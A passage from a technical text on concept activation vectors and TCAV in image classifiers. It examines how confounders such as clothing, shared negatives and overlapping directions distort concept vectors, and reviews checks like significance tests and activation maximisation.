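Selectivity can mislead, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Activations can contain the information needed to predict random labels, because the activation for "walk" normally identifies the word, and the word determines its label. The control rests on the false assumption that the probe alone is responsible for accuracy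 on the random task.

A control with arbitrary labels adds little to an ordinary held-out test when the photographs are unrelated. Each picture occurs only once, so memorising its label doesn't help with new pictures, and the control accuracy will be about 50%. The control is useful when something recurs across pictures, such as an animal, a camera or a source.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other relationship between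 states and labels. All 50 probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

An analyst could do the same with pictures by shuffling the "striped" labels only among pictures from the same source. If all the striped pictures come from a texture collection and all the negatives from ImageNet, the shuffle changes nothing, because every picture within a source has the same label. The control then scores as high as the real classifier, so selectivity is zero. With these pictures, even perfect accuracy can't show whether the network encodes stripes or the source. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is too strong unless the control preserves any other cues that could predict the label.

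### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a different objection in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network first recognises a toilet and then uses it to recognise the bathroom. They argue that this can't be right if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms.

They measured difficulty with average precision. For the concept "toilet", for example, they ranked all the pictures by the classifier's score. At each picture that shows a toilet, they calculated the share of pictures ranked at least that high that show one, and then they averaged these shares. Rare concepts get lower average precision for the same quality of ranking, so the researchers adjusted all the values to a common frequency. The median average precision was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene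 classes.

They also looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten scene classes according to IBD, a method that breaks a prediction down into a weighted sum of concept vectors. Every class had at least one concept that was harder than the class itself. Three of the classes are below.

| Scene class | Adjusted average precision (%) | The same measure for its top concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
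| Bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

The comparison is uneven because the class scores come from the scene network being explained, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers fitted to the activations of a different network, trained on ImageNet. Some concepts may be easier to recover from one network than from the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried activations from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference, so the mismatch is probably not the main problem.

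The unequal training matters more. Training adjusted every layer of the network for the scene classes, but for the concepts it fitted only a linear classifier to the fixed layers, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. A low score for "bathtub" may therefore mean only that the classifier had too few examples of bathtubs. A fairer test would fit linear classifiers for both classes and concepts to the same fixed activations, with equal numbers of examples.

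Even a fair test wouldn't settle the matter, because a network can combine weak clues into a more accurate prediction. Suppose a network has five clues to whether a room is a bathroom, each clue is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the five is right about 84% of the time, though the gain would be smaller if the clues tended to be wrong about the same pictures. The class is then easier to recognise than any of the clues, even though the network relies only on them. So an explanation can be correct even if its concepts are harder to learn than the class, contrary to what Ramaswamy and colleagues claim.

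Their objection is stronger for the concepts with the lowest accuracy. An accuracy of 9.6% for "screen door" gives the analyst little evidence that the network encodes screen doors well enough to use them, and an explanation that features them may rest on a correlation. She should report each concept's held-out accuracy next to its TCAV score so that readers can see which scores rely on a usable classifier.

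### Concepts without a single direction

The earlier case, with striped pictures on both sides of the plain ones, can occur in a layer with only one number, z. Plain pictures have z = 0, vertical stripes have z = 2 and horizontal stripes have z = −2. If half the pictures are plain, a quarter have vertical stripes and a quarter have horizontal stripes, the best linear classifier puts its boundary at, say, 1. It classifies the plain pictures and the vertical stripes correctly but misses the horizontal ones, so its accuracy is 75%. The non-linear rule "striped if z² is above 1" classifies every picture correctly.

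The TCAV score fails in the same example. Let the zebra logit be 5z², which is 20 for a picture with either kind of stripes and 0 for a plain one. The analyst's vector points towards vertical stripes, so the sensitivity is 10z, which is 20 for a zebra with vertical stripes and −20 for one with horizontal stripes. If the zebra photographs contain equal numbers of both, the score is 0.5, the value expected when a concept has no consistent effect, even though the logit depends only on stripes.

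Concept activation regions deal with this by drawing a curved boundary around the concept examples. Here the region would be everything below −1 and everything above 1. The score for a class is the share of its pictures whose activations fall inside the region, which is 1 for these zebras. But the score measures only whether the layer represents zebras as striped, so it would be the same even if the later layers ignored stripes.

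Concept gradients, a method that Bai and colleagues proposed in 2023, keep the link to the output. The analyst fits a model g that predicts the concept from the activation and need not be linear, then compares the slope of the class logit with the slope of g. With one number, the result is the change in the logit per unit of the concept:

h′(z) / g′(z)

If g(z) = z², this is 10z / 2z = 5 for both kinds of striped zebra, so the opposite signs disappear.

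The more flexible a classifier is, the weaker its success is as evidence that the network encodes the concept. A powerful enough classifier can detect stripes from raw pixels alone. If an analyst needs such a classifier to find stripes in a layer, the classifier, not the network, may be recognising them. She would have to show that it does better on the trained network's activations than on an untrained network's, using the same pictures.

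Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that when a linear classifier fails, the network may not have learned the concept, or it may encode the concept non-linearly. They add that the failure is easy to notice because accuracy will be poor. This is true only on held-out pictures, because their classifiers perfectly separated the pictures used for fitting for every concept they tried.

Before concluding that the network doesn't encode the concept, it is worth ruling out that the analyst chose the wrong layer or has too few examples. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, the held-out accuracy of linear classifiers kept rising as the number of concept examples grew from 10 to 250. With 50 examples, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.8% when each unit's activation was averaged over the grid positions, so that the classifier no longer had to learn about a car separately in every part of the picture.

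If accuracy stays near chance at every layer despite plenty of examples, the analyst should not compute a TCAV score for the concept, because the vector does not reliably represent it. She also can't conclude that the network ignores the concept. The zebra logit in the one-number layer depended entirely on stripes, but a linear classifier would have failed to detect them if the activations had been arranged slightly differently.

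## When the vector captures clothing or another companion of the concept

An analyst who searches the web for "striped" may get mostly photographs of shirts. If her negatives are random photographs, few of them will show clothing. The two sets then differ in clothing as well as stripes, which violates the third premise. A classifier fitted to these sets uses whatever separates them, and nothing in the procedure favours stripes over clothing.

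Clothing is a confounder here, a feature that accompanies the concept in the data. If the vector responds to clothing as well as stripes, it is entangled with clothing. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) defines entanglement strictly, requiring every picture of the second concept to have a larger dot product with the vector than every picture without it. Real pictures rarely meet this condition, so comparing the average dot products of the two groups is more practical.

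A ready-made collection can have the same problem. Pictures labeled "striped" can show any striped object, so the analyst has to look through them and count how many show fabric. Zebras would be a worse problem than shirts if she wants to test the zebra class. If a fifth of her striped examples showed zebras and none of her negatives did, the vector would include a fifth of the shift caused by manes, hooves and grassland. The zebra logit could then rise along the vector even if the network ignored stripes.

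A concept's companions can also be hard to guess in advance. Nicolson and colleagues found that, in an ImageNet classifier, the vectors most similar to the sidewalk vector were those for bicycle, road and hedge. The hedge vector was similar because many of the example hedges stood beside a path or road.

### Chief executives, neckties and aprons

Several of Kim and colleagues' results involve clothing. To check what a vector stood for, they took pictures they had not used to fit it and ranked them by the cosine similarity between each picture's activation and the vector. The top three striped pictures for a "CEO" vector showed pinstripes, and the top three necktie pictures for a "model women" vector showed women wearing neckties.

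Kim and colleagues offer these rankings as evidence that the vectors match their concepts, but the "CEO" ranking is better evidence of a confounder. A photograph can show a suit, a tie or an office but not that someone runs a company, so a "CEO" vector has to consist of such companions. The researchers themselves suggest that the pinstripes may relate to a chief executive's suit or tie.

The necktie ranking is ambiguous. Unlike a photograph of a necktie on a hanger, a photograph of a woman in a necktie shows a person, a face and a pose as well as a woman. If men in similar poses ranked just as high, the vector would represent something like "portrait". Kim and colleagues also suggest ranking pictures to reveal biases in the concept examples, which seems a better use of the method than confirming that the vector captures the intended concept.

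A similar doubt applies to Kim and colleagues' finding that the concept "female" is highly relevant to the class "apron". The network may have learned the association from training photographs of aprons that mostly showed women. But the finding could also reflect the pictures used to build the concept vector. If the pictures for "female" contained more dresses than the negative examples did, the vector would point partly towards dresses, which resemble aprons. Kim and colleagues describe no control for clothing. They mention Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of face photographs, as a convenient source for testing gender. These photographs show little clothing, so a vector built from them would be more likely to point partly towards hair, make-up and jewellery.

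An analyst could test this by using photographs of women as concept examples and photographs of men as negatives, all wearing the same clothes, such as hospital scrubs. If the score for "apron" stayed high, clothing could not explain it. Until someone does this, the result supports only the claim that something more common in the pictures of women than in the negatives raises the apron logit.

### How clothing enters the vector

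The formula for the mean difference, u + (p − q)w, gives the size of the error. Suppose stripes add 1 to the first number in a two-number layer and clothing adds 2 to the second, so u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 2). If 80% of the concept examples and 10% of the negatives show clothing, then

mean difference = (1, 0) + (0.8 − 0.1) × (0, 2) = (1, 1.4)

The cosine similarity between the "striped" vector and the direction for stripes is 0.58, an angle of about 54 degrees. Clothing contributes more to the vector than stripes do.

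To turn the vector into a classifier, the analyst can take the dot product of each activation with (1, 1.4) and put the boundary halfway between the two group averages, at 1.76. The constant b doesn't affect the answers, so the table leaves it out.

| Picture | Activation | Total | Classifier's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Striped shirt | (1, 2) | 3.8 | striped |
| Zebra | (1, 0) | 1.0 | not striped |
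| Plain shirt | (0, 2) | 2.8 | striped |
| Plain landscape | (0, 0) | 0 | not striped |

The classifier gets the zebra and the plain shirt wrong, but its held-out accuracy is 85% because 80% of the concept examples show clothing and 90% of the negatives don't. New pictures from the same sources contain the same mixture, so testing on them doesn't reveal the mistake.

Scaled to length one, the vector is (0.58, 0.81). If a class's logit has the gradient (0, 1) at every picture, it depends on clothing and not on stripes. The conceptual sensitivity is still 0.81 and the TCAV score is 1, so the class appears to depend on stripes.

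Another class has the gradient (0.5, −1), so stripes raise its logit and clothing lowers it, as one might expect for zebras. The sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.58 − 0.81 = −0.52 and the score is 0, so stripes wrongly appear to lower the logit. For this class, the sensitivity has the wrong sign whenever clothing is more than 25 percentage points more common among the concept examples than among the negatives.

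Kim and colleagues' significance test would not detect either error, because about 10% of the photographs in each new random set would again show clothing. Collecting more striped pictures from the same search also wouldn't help, because the error depends on the shares p and q, not on the number of pictures.

Fitting a classifier can reduce the error, depending on how cleanly the layer encodes stripes. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, is easy to calculate here. Each coordinate of its normal is the mean difference divided by the variance within the groups, as long as the two coordinates vary independently within each group. Suppose random noise gives both coordinates a variance of 0.5. The second coordinate has a further 0.5 on average, because each group mixes pictures with and without clothing. The normal is then

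(1 / 0.5, 1.4 / 1.0) = (2, 1.4)

Its cosine with the stripes direction is 0.82, higher than 0.58, but the second class still gets a negative sensitivity. If the noise variance were 0.1, the normal would be about (10, 2.3), with a cosine of 0.97, and the sensitivity would correctly be positive. So the classifier's vector contains more of the companion when the concept is harder to read from the layer.

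### Vectors fitted without any example of the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a classifier could recognise a concept after fitting to pictures that didn't contain it. They started from the ordinary classifiers for object concepts described in the previous section. For a concept such as "horse", they followed these steps:

1. They ran the ordinary classifier on further pictures without horses and kept the ones it wrongly classified as "horse", until they had 50 of these false positives.
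2. They fitted a second classifier with the false positives in place of the horses, against the same 50 negatives that the first had used.
3. They tested the second classifier on the same held-out pictures as the first.

The second classifiers averaged 74%, only seven points below the ordinary ones, although no picture used to fit them contained the concept. The mean cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

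The same thing happens in the stripes example, where the classifier in the table mistakes plain shirts for striped pictures. The mean difference between plain shirts and the random photographs is (0, 1.8), which has no stripe component. This difference vector has a cosine of 0.81 with the original vector and the same 85% held-out accuracy on "striped".

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both vectors use the same 50 negatives. If the horses, the false positives and the negatives were three random samples from one source, their averages would differ only by chance, but the two mean-difference vectors would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because both subtract the same average. The 0.44 for sink and toilet is probably too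 low a baseline, because each has its own negatives.

The selection step raises the cosine further. The false-positive pictures lie far along the first vector, so any vector that points towards them will tend to point the same way, whatever the first vector represents.

Shared negatives can't explain the 74% accuracy, because chance features of 50 negatives don't help classify new pictures. But the false positives came from the first classifier, which was fitted to real examples. For "car", some may show an empty road and others a lorry, which shares wheels and metal with a car. A vector learned from lorries would be much closer to the intended concept than one learned from roads. A cleaner test would use pictures of empty roads collected without the first classifier.

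Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found separate evidence that scenery matters. They generated a picture whose activation closely matched the "car" vector, and it appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road. Their tests with replaced backgrounds, which the next section covers, also support this. The false-positive experiment gives good reason to distrust accuracy as proof of meaning, but it doesn't measure how much of a vector comes from the concept's companions.

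### Choosing negatives for a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues examined the choice of negatives. They trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91. They then made vectors for medical concepts that experts had labelled in another collection, using 70 pictures per concept. The experts had labelled vascular structures, for example, as regular, irregular or absent.

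They also labelled three possible confounders by hand: rulers in the picture, dark corners left by a circular aperture, and black rectangles at the borders. A network could learn to use these even though none of them is a property of the lesion.

| Concepts | Negatives | Classifier accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | random lesion photographs | 50–65% |
| Medical | photographs labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
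| Confounders | random lesion photographs | 80–90% |

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the confounders are easier because they are simpler. Accuracy in the first row is probably also low because the random lesion photographs used as negatives can contain the medical concept. If 40% of them did, even a perfect detector would score only 80% accuracy.

Using photographs labelled "absent" as negatives improved the accuracy but changed what the vectors meant. The vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11, although one would expect them to point in roughly opposite directions. "Regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues think that the shared negatives caused it.

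A small calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the presence of any vascular structures shifts the activation by s. Regular structures add a further shift r at right angles to s, and irregular ones subtract it. With "absent" photographs as negatives, the two mean-difference vectors are

regular = s + r

irregular = s − r

Both contain s, so each partly represents "has vascular structures". Their cosine is positive whenever s is longer than r. A value of 0.11 would mean s was about 12% longer than r.

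Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the vectors don't represent the concepts in their labels, and that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful TCAV scores. This is slightly too strong for the "absent" set. The vector s + r would be valid for "regular vascular structures rather than none", but not as a measure of regularity, which is probably what a doctor would take the label to mean. To measure regularity, the analyst could use regular structures as the concept examples and irregular ones as the negatives, which gives the vector 2r.

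The scores did not reveal the problem. The irregular and atypical concepts scored high for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect, and the results looked much the same with either set of negatives. Someone who judged the vectors by whether their scores made medical sense would have accepted them.

The confounder vectors were more accurate, but their scores were still inconclusive on the main question. There was weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. For rulers, the scores suggested a positive influence on the malignant class at one layer and a negative influence at another, although the accuracies at the two layers differed by less than 1%.

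### Repairing the pictures

As with relative concept vectors, the obvious fix is to make the companion equally common in both groups. If plain shirts make up 80% of the negatives, then p − q = 0 and the mean difference is (1, 0), the direction for stripes. This corrects both sensitivity scores, giving 0 for the class that does not depend on stripes and 0.5 for the class whose score increases with stripes.

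*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that, for a vector representing a confounder, the pictures with and without the confounder should usually come from the same class. Otherwise, the mean difference mixes the confounder with whatever defines the class. To make a vector for rulers, for instance, an analyst would compare photographs of melanomas with and without a ruler. If she mixed the classes and rulers were more common beside melanomas, her "ruler" vector would point partly towards melanoma.

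Matching removes only the companions that the analyst thinks of. If she balances clothing, the striped pictures may still contain more people, indoor scenes or close-ups than the others. Matching on five yes-or-no features requires pictures for 32 combinations, and some of these will have few or none. Matching is impossible if the concept and its companion always occur together, as in one of the synthetic datasets of red triangles that a later section describes.

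*ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that methods which analyse one concept at a time can't separate that concept's contribution from those of all the concepts that correlate with it. The calculation with plain shirts shows that these methods can remove a known companion if suitable pictures exist. But the objection holds for companions that nobody has labelled, and there may be many.

The analyst must also decide what belongs to the concept. Nicolson and colleagues give the example of the sky, which is often blue. If the analyst uses blue walls and blue water as negative examples for "sky", she removes most of the blue from the vector. That is right if she wants to know whether the network recognises skies apart from their colour, but wrong if blue is part of what she means by "sky".

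The analyst could also repair the vector by varying the contexts in which the concept appears, adding striped awnings, fish and wallpaper until only 30% of her examples show clothing. If she keeps the original negatives, the vector becomes (1, 0.4), and its cosine with the stripes direction is 0.93. The second class's sensitivity is then barely positive.

The mean difference is computed from averages, so if 99 of 100 concept examples share a companion, the one exception barely changes it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that mean-difference vectors were fairly accurate with few pictures but, unlike classifiers, didn't improve with more. An analyst with a large and varied collection may therefore do better with a classifier, even though Pahde and colleagues found evidence that the mean difference is closer to the concept's true direction when only the concept varies.

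She can sometimes create variety by editing the pictures. In the melanoma study, the vector for dark borders seemed to represent mainly borders at the top. Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the pictures horizontally and vertically so that the borders appeared on different sides. This raised the accuracy for all three confounders and made more of the scores significant, but the "dark borders" vector was nearly as lopsided as before.

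A third option is to add hard negatives, pictures without the concept that the classifier wrongly accepts. In the stripes example, these are plain shirts. Correcting a mean difference can take many of them. Suppose the analyst has 60 negatives, six with clothing, and adds 50 plain shirts. Clothing now appears in 56 of 110 negatives, or 51%, so the vector is about (1, 0.58), and the second class still gets the wrong sign. To reach 80%, she would need to add 210 plain shirts instead of 50, or replace 42 of the original negatives without clothing with plain shirts.

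She can also overcorrect by using only plain shirts as negatives. The vector is then (1, −0.4), which points away from clothing, so stripes appear to lower the score of the class with the gradient (0, 1). Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend hard negatives for future work but don't test them.

### Outlines and projections

If people have outlined the concept in each picture, the analyst can use the outlines to fit the vector. At each position in the layer's grid, she multiplies the activations by the vector's weights and adds up the results. She adjusts the weights until these sums are high inside the outlines and low outside them. A road next to a car should then no longer contribute to the car vector, because it lies outside the outline.

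Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried this on the same object concepts. The pictures that best matched their ordinary "car" vector showed whole scenes with roads and buildings, while those that best matched the outline-based vector showed shiny car parts. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, the outline-based vectors had an average accuracy of 59.0%, compared with 55.1% for the ordinary classifiers. On unaltered pictures, the outline-based vectors were less accurate, averaging 63.3% compared with 82.9%.

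Averaging the two vectors for each concept, after first averaging the activations over the grid, recovered most of the loss. This gave 84.8% on unaltered pictures and 58.6% with new backgrounds. The best method reached only 60.7% with new backgrounds, where guessing would give 50%. The edited pictures look unnatural, which may account for part of the remaining difficulty.

Outlines can't separate stripes from clothing, because the stripes on a shirt occupy the same pixels as the shirt. They can separate a concept from companions elsewhere in the picture, such as a car from the road under it, but they don't work for concepts without a location, such as "greyscale photograph". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that outline-based vectors tended to capture textures, such as shiny metal, more than features that distinguish the object, such as wheels.

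Alternatively, the analyst can correct the vector after fitting it. If she has a unit vector c for the companion, she can remove the part of the concept vector v that lies along it:

corrected v = v − (v · c)c

For the stripes vector (0.58, 0.81) and the clothing direction (0, 1), the formula gives (0.58, 0). Scaling this to length one gives (1, 0), the right answer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues applied the formula to the "car" vector, using the vector from the false positives as c. In the new artificial picture, the vegetation and road were far less prominent.

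The formula removes everything along c, including any part that belongs to the concept. A vector learned from false positives may contain wheels and metal, because a classifier could mistake lorries for cars. Removing that vector would then remove part of the car concept too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out a further assumption, that projecting out the vector works better than adding the false positives to the negatives and fitting again.

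### Beards and neckties

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) correct many concept vectors at once. Their main dataset is CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "wearing necktie", "mustache" and "young". Beards and neckties often occur together because both are mostly found on men. In networks trained to recognise blond hair, mean-difference vectors for such concepts pointed in similar directions. The full set of vectors fell into two groups, one for features associated with women and the other for those associated with men.

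Erogullari and colleagues adjust all the vectors together to minimise

error of the separate vectors + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a concept vector of length one, so CCᵀ is a table of the cosines between all pairs. I is what that table would be if all the vectors were at right angles to each other, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. For three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.1 and 0, it is 2 × (0.36 + 0.01) = 0.74, because each pair appears twice. α sets the weight of the penalty, and the researchers can also give extra weight to chosen pairs, such as beard and necktie.

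After 300 passes of adjustment, the vectors were at or very near right angles, and their average AUROC had fallen only slightly. In a second experiment, Erogullari and colleagues tried values of α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values between about 10⁻⁴ and 1 produced right angles and a slightly higher AUROC than without the penalty. Above 1, AUROC dropped sharply because the penalty outweighed the fit to the pictures.

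The averages combine concepts with different results. Of the 40, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC, "young" lost the most, and "black hair" hardly changed. An analyst who cares about one concept should therefore check that concept's figure.

In another test, on a network that generates faces, moving the internal activation along the original "wearing necktie" vector added a necktie but also features such as a moustache and glasses. The corrected vector added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. This is direct evidence that the correction can isolate a concept, although it rests on a few example pictures from a different network.

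In a more controlled test, the researchers planted a confounder by printing a timestamp on 40% of the pictures with blond hair and on 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and to 10% of those without. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the timestamp as a clue to blond hair. They then tried to remove the clue by subtracting each activation's component along the timestamp vector.

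The original vector helped only slightly on pictures with timestamps and significantly reduced accuracy on pictures without them. With the corrected vector, the network did well on both.

The formula for the mean difference helps explain this. The box is 40 percentage points more common with a timestamp than without one, so the original vector contains 0.4 of the box's shift. If blond and other hair were equally common, 99% of the timestamped pictures would show blond hair, compared with 38% of the rest. The vector would then contain about 0.6 of the shift for blond hair, and subtracting the vector would remove much of the information the network needs. Taking both groups from pictures of blond people would have prevented the hair error without any drawback, but the box's shift would have remained in the vector.

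### Whether related concepts should be at right angles

The penalty assumes that distinct concepts have directions at right angles. Kim and colleagues describe overlap as natural and expected for related concepts. If a network encodes two concepts in overlapping directions, forcing their vectors apart misrepresents how the network encodes them.

Suppose stripes shift the activation along (1, 0) and clothing shifts it along (0.6, 0.8), so the true directions have a cosine of 0.6. Projecting clothing out of the stripes vector leaves the direction (0.8, −0.6). If a class's logit has the gradient (0, −1), clothing lowers the logit and stripes have no effect on it. But the sensitivity along the corrected vector is 0.6, so the class gets a TCAV score of 1 for stripes.

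The corrected vector still detects stripes well. Its dot product with the clothing direction is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so adding clothing to a picture doesn't change the activation's dot product with the vector, while adding stripes raises it. Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC, which measures this kind of detection, as a proxy for whether a vector points the right way. But conceptual sensitivity requires the direction in which stripes move the activation, and the corrected vector points in a different direction whenever the concepts overlap. A stable AUROC therefore doesn't show that the corrected vectors are suitable for TCAV.

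Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect the method to need many vectors trained together, because most directions in such a large space are already nearly at right angles, and penalising the cosines between a few vectors does little to narrow down the correct directions.

Mutually exclusive concepts cause a further difficulty. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures in which each shape had only one colour, and the vectors for different colours pointed partly away from each other. The vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". Forcing these vectors to be at right angles would hide a relationship that holds in the pictures and that the network had apparently learned.

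Whether the penalty is appropriate depends on where the overlap comes from. In the timestamp test, much of it came from how the pictures were mixed, and removing it was an improvement. To find the source of the overlap between beards and neckties, an analyst could make the necktie vector from pictures of bearded men with and without neckties, and the beard vector from pictures of men in neckties with and without beards. If the cosine between the new vectors is close to zero, the original overlap came from the choice of pictures, and she no longer needs the penalty. If the cosine stays high after she balances the other companions she can think of, the network probably encodes the two concepts in overlapping directions. She should then keep the vectors as they are and report the cosine next to both TCAV scores.

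## Checks on what a concept vector picks out

Balancing the pictures controls only for the features that the analyst knows tend to appear with the concept, so she also needs to check the finished vector. A vector can pass several of the checks below and still represent something other than the intended concept.

### The significance test

Kim and colleagues' significance test guards against a score that depends on one lucky draw of random negatives. The analyst keeps the concept examples, draws new negatives, fits a new vector and computes a new TCAV score. Kim and colleagues typically do this 500 times. They then run a two-sided t-test, which compares the average score's distance from 0.5 with the scatter between runs:

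t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. With many runs, chance alone produces a t above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time.

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, m. They set m = 2, which would lower a 5% limit to 2.5%. This is lenient for an analyst who tests ten concepts at ten layers. Even if none of the concepts mattered, an average of 2.5 of her 100 tests would pass.

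Nicolson and colleagues replace the fixed value of 0.5 with a measured baseline. They make random vectors by using one set of random photographs as the concept examples and another as the negatives. They then test whether the concept's average score differs from the random vectors' average, using 30 runs and requiring p < 0.01.

The baseline is usually close to 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. But a sensitivity of exactly zero never counts as positive. If the gradient were zero for a fifth of the class's images, the random vectors' scores would average 0.4, and testing against 0.5 could show a negative effect that doesn't exist.

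Repetition matters most at layers where a single vector's TCAV score is extreme. If only linear steps follow a layer, every image has the same gradient, so any one vector scores exactly 0 or 1, and about half of all random vectors would score 1. Nicolson and colleagues don't use TCAV at such layers.

Kim and colleagues give one example of the test. For the class "zebra", the concept "dotted" had a high score in at least one layer of GoogLeNet. The test rejected those "dotted" vectors, and "striped" was consistently the most important concept among the vectors that passed. They count this as a success because zebras have stripes, not dots. But this is a single case, judged by what they expected to find, and it doesn't show how often the test rejects a concept that the network does use.

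#### Why a confounder passes

The test redraws only the negatives, so it can't detect a companion feature, such as clothing, in the concept examples. In the earlier example, 80% of the striped pictures and 10% of the random photographs showed clothing. If each run used 60 negatives, usually between two and ten of them would show clothing. The mean difference would then range from about (1, 1.27) to (1, 1.53), with an average of (1, 1.4).

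The class whose logit depends on clothing and not on stripes has positive sensitivity to every one of these vectors, so its score for "striped" is 1 in every run. A confounded concept can therefore give perfectly consistent scores across runs, just as Kim and colleagues write that a meaningful concept should.

#### How many runs, and how many negatives in each

A significant effect may also be very small. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 30 runs, t is 0.8 and the concept fails the significance test, but with 500 runs, t is 3.4 and it passes. The analyst should therefore report the average score alongside the p-value.

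Researchers disagree about how to divide a fixed supply of random photographs between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau split 2,000 photographs into varying numbers of sets, and the variance of the average score fell as the number of sets rose. This supports their advice to average several runs, but they recommend one large set when the vector's direction is what matters, for example to remove a bias from the network.

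Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller sets make each vector noisier. They propose computing one vector from all the photographs and using it to calculate their smooth score. Under their assumptions, which include normally distributed sensitivities, one setting of α gives a score with the same expected value as the multi-run average and no more variance. Another setting gives the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive.

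Both proposals deal only with sampling noise. As the number of random photographs grows, the vector in the clothing example approaches (1, 1.4), which is still about 54 degrees from the direction for stripes.

### Agreement between layers

A concept can pass the significance test at two layers but have opposite effects on the same class. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, the scores for "cross" suggested a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, even though the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at both. In an ImageNet network, "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but the earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it.

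The paper measures agreement between layers as |2a − 1|, where a is the share of layers whose score is above the random baseline. If four of five layers are above it, agreement is 0.6. Average agreement was 0.84 for the synthetic pictures and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, but 14% of the ImageNet values were 0.5 or lower. The measure needs its own baseline, because five layers placed above or below the random baseline by coin toss would have an average agreement of about 0.38.

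We can expect some disagreement between layers. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors at two layers can have the same effect for every input only if the calculation between the layers is linear, or linear plus a part that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier layer's vector. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. Testing several layers therefore keeps the analyst from relying on an unrepresentative one, but it doesn't rule out a confound such as clothing, which every layer may encode.

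### Sorting and generating pictures

Kim and colleagues found the pinstripes at the top of their "CEO" ranking by sorting unseen pictures by their similarity to the vector.

The choice of test pictures limits what ranking them can reveal. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ranked 100 pictures that all contained the concept, so a picture of an empty road could not appear at the top of the "car" ranking. They found that such rankings gave an overview of a vector but were less effective than other methods at exposing spurious correlations.

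The top of a ranking can also look right when the vector is wrong. In the clothing example, striped shirts had the highest total, so if the collection contains many of them, the first page of results shows only stripes. The mistake shows further down, where plain shirts rank above zebras. The analyst should look at pictures from the whole range and include some that have the suspected companion but not the concept, such as plain shirts.

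#### Activation maximisation

She can also generate a picture that matches the vector, which frees her from the contents of any collection. Starting from a random image, she calculates which small changes to the pixels would increase

f(x) · v / ‖f(x)‖

She makes those changes and repeats the process many times. On its own, this tends to produce fine-grained noise that scores highly but shows nothing recognisable. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore randomly rotate, rescale and crop the image between steps, so that only patterns that still score highly after these transformations accumulate.

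Kim and colleagues used the technique on vectors for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and judged that the results reflected the concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found scenery that appears with the concept. The images for their ordinary classifier vectors showed boats with water and horses with grass or hay, while the images for their outline-based vectors showed less of this scenery.

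Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues themselves cite two reasons to be careful with such images. Zimmermann and colleagues found in 2021 that synthetic images explained little more than natural photographs that activate the network strongly. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2023 that image networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones. So a road in the generated image is a good reason to test the "car" vector on pictures of empty roads, but the absence of a road doesn't prove that the vector ignores roads.

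### Maps of where a vector responds

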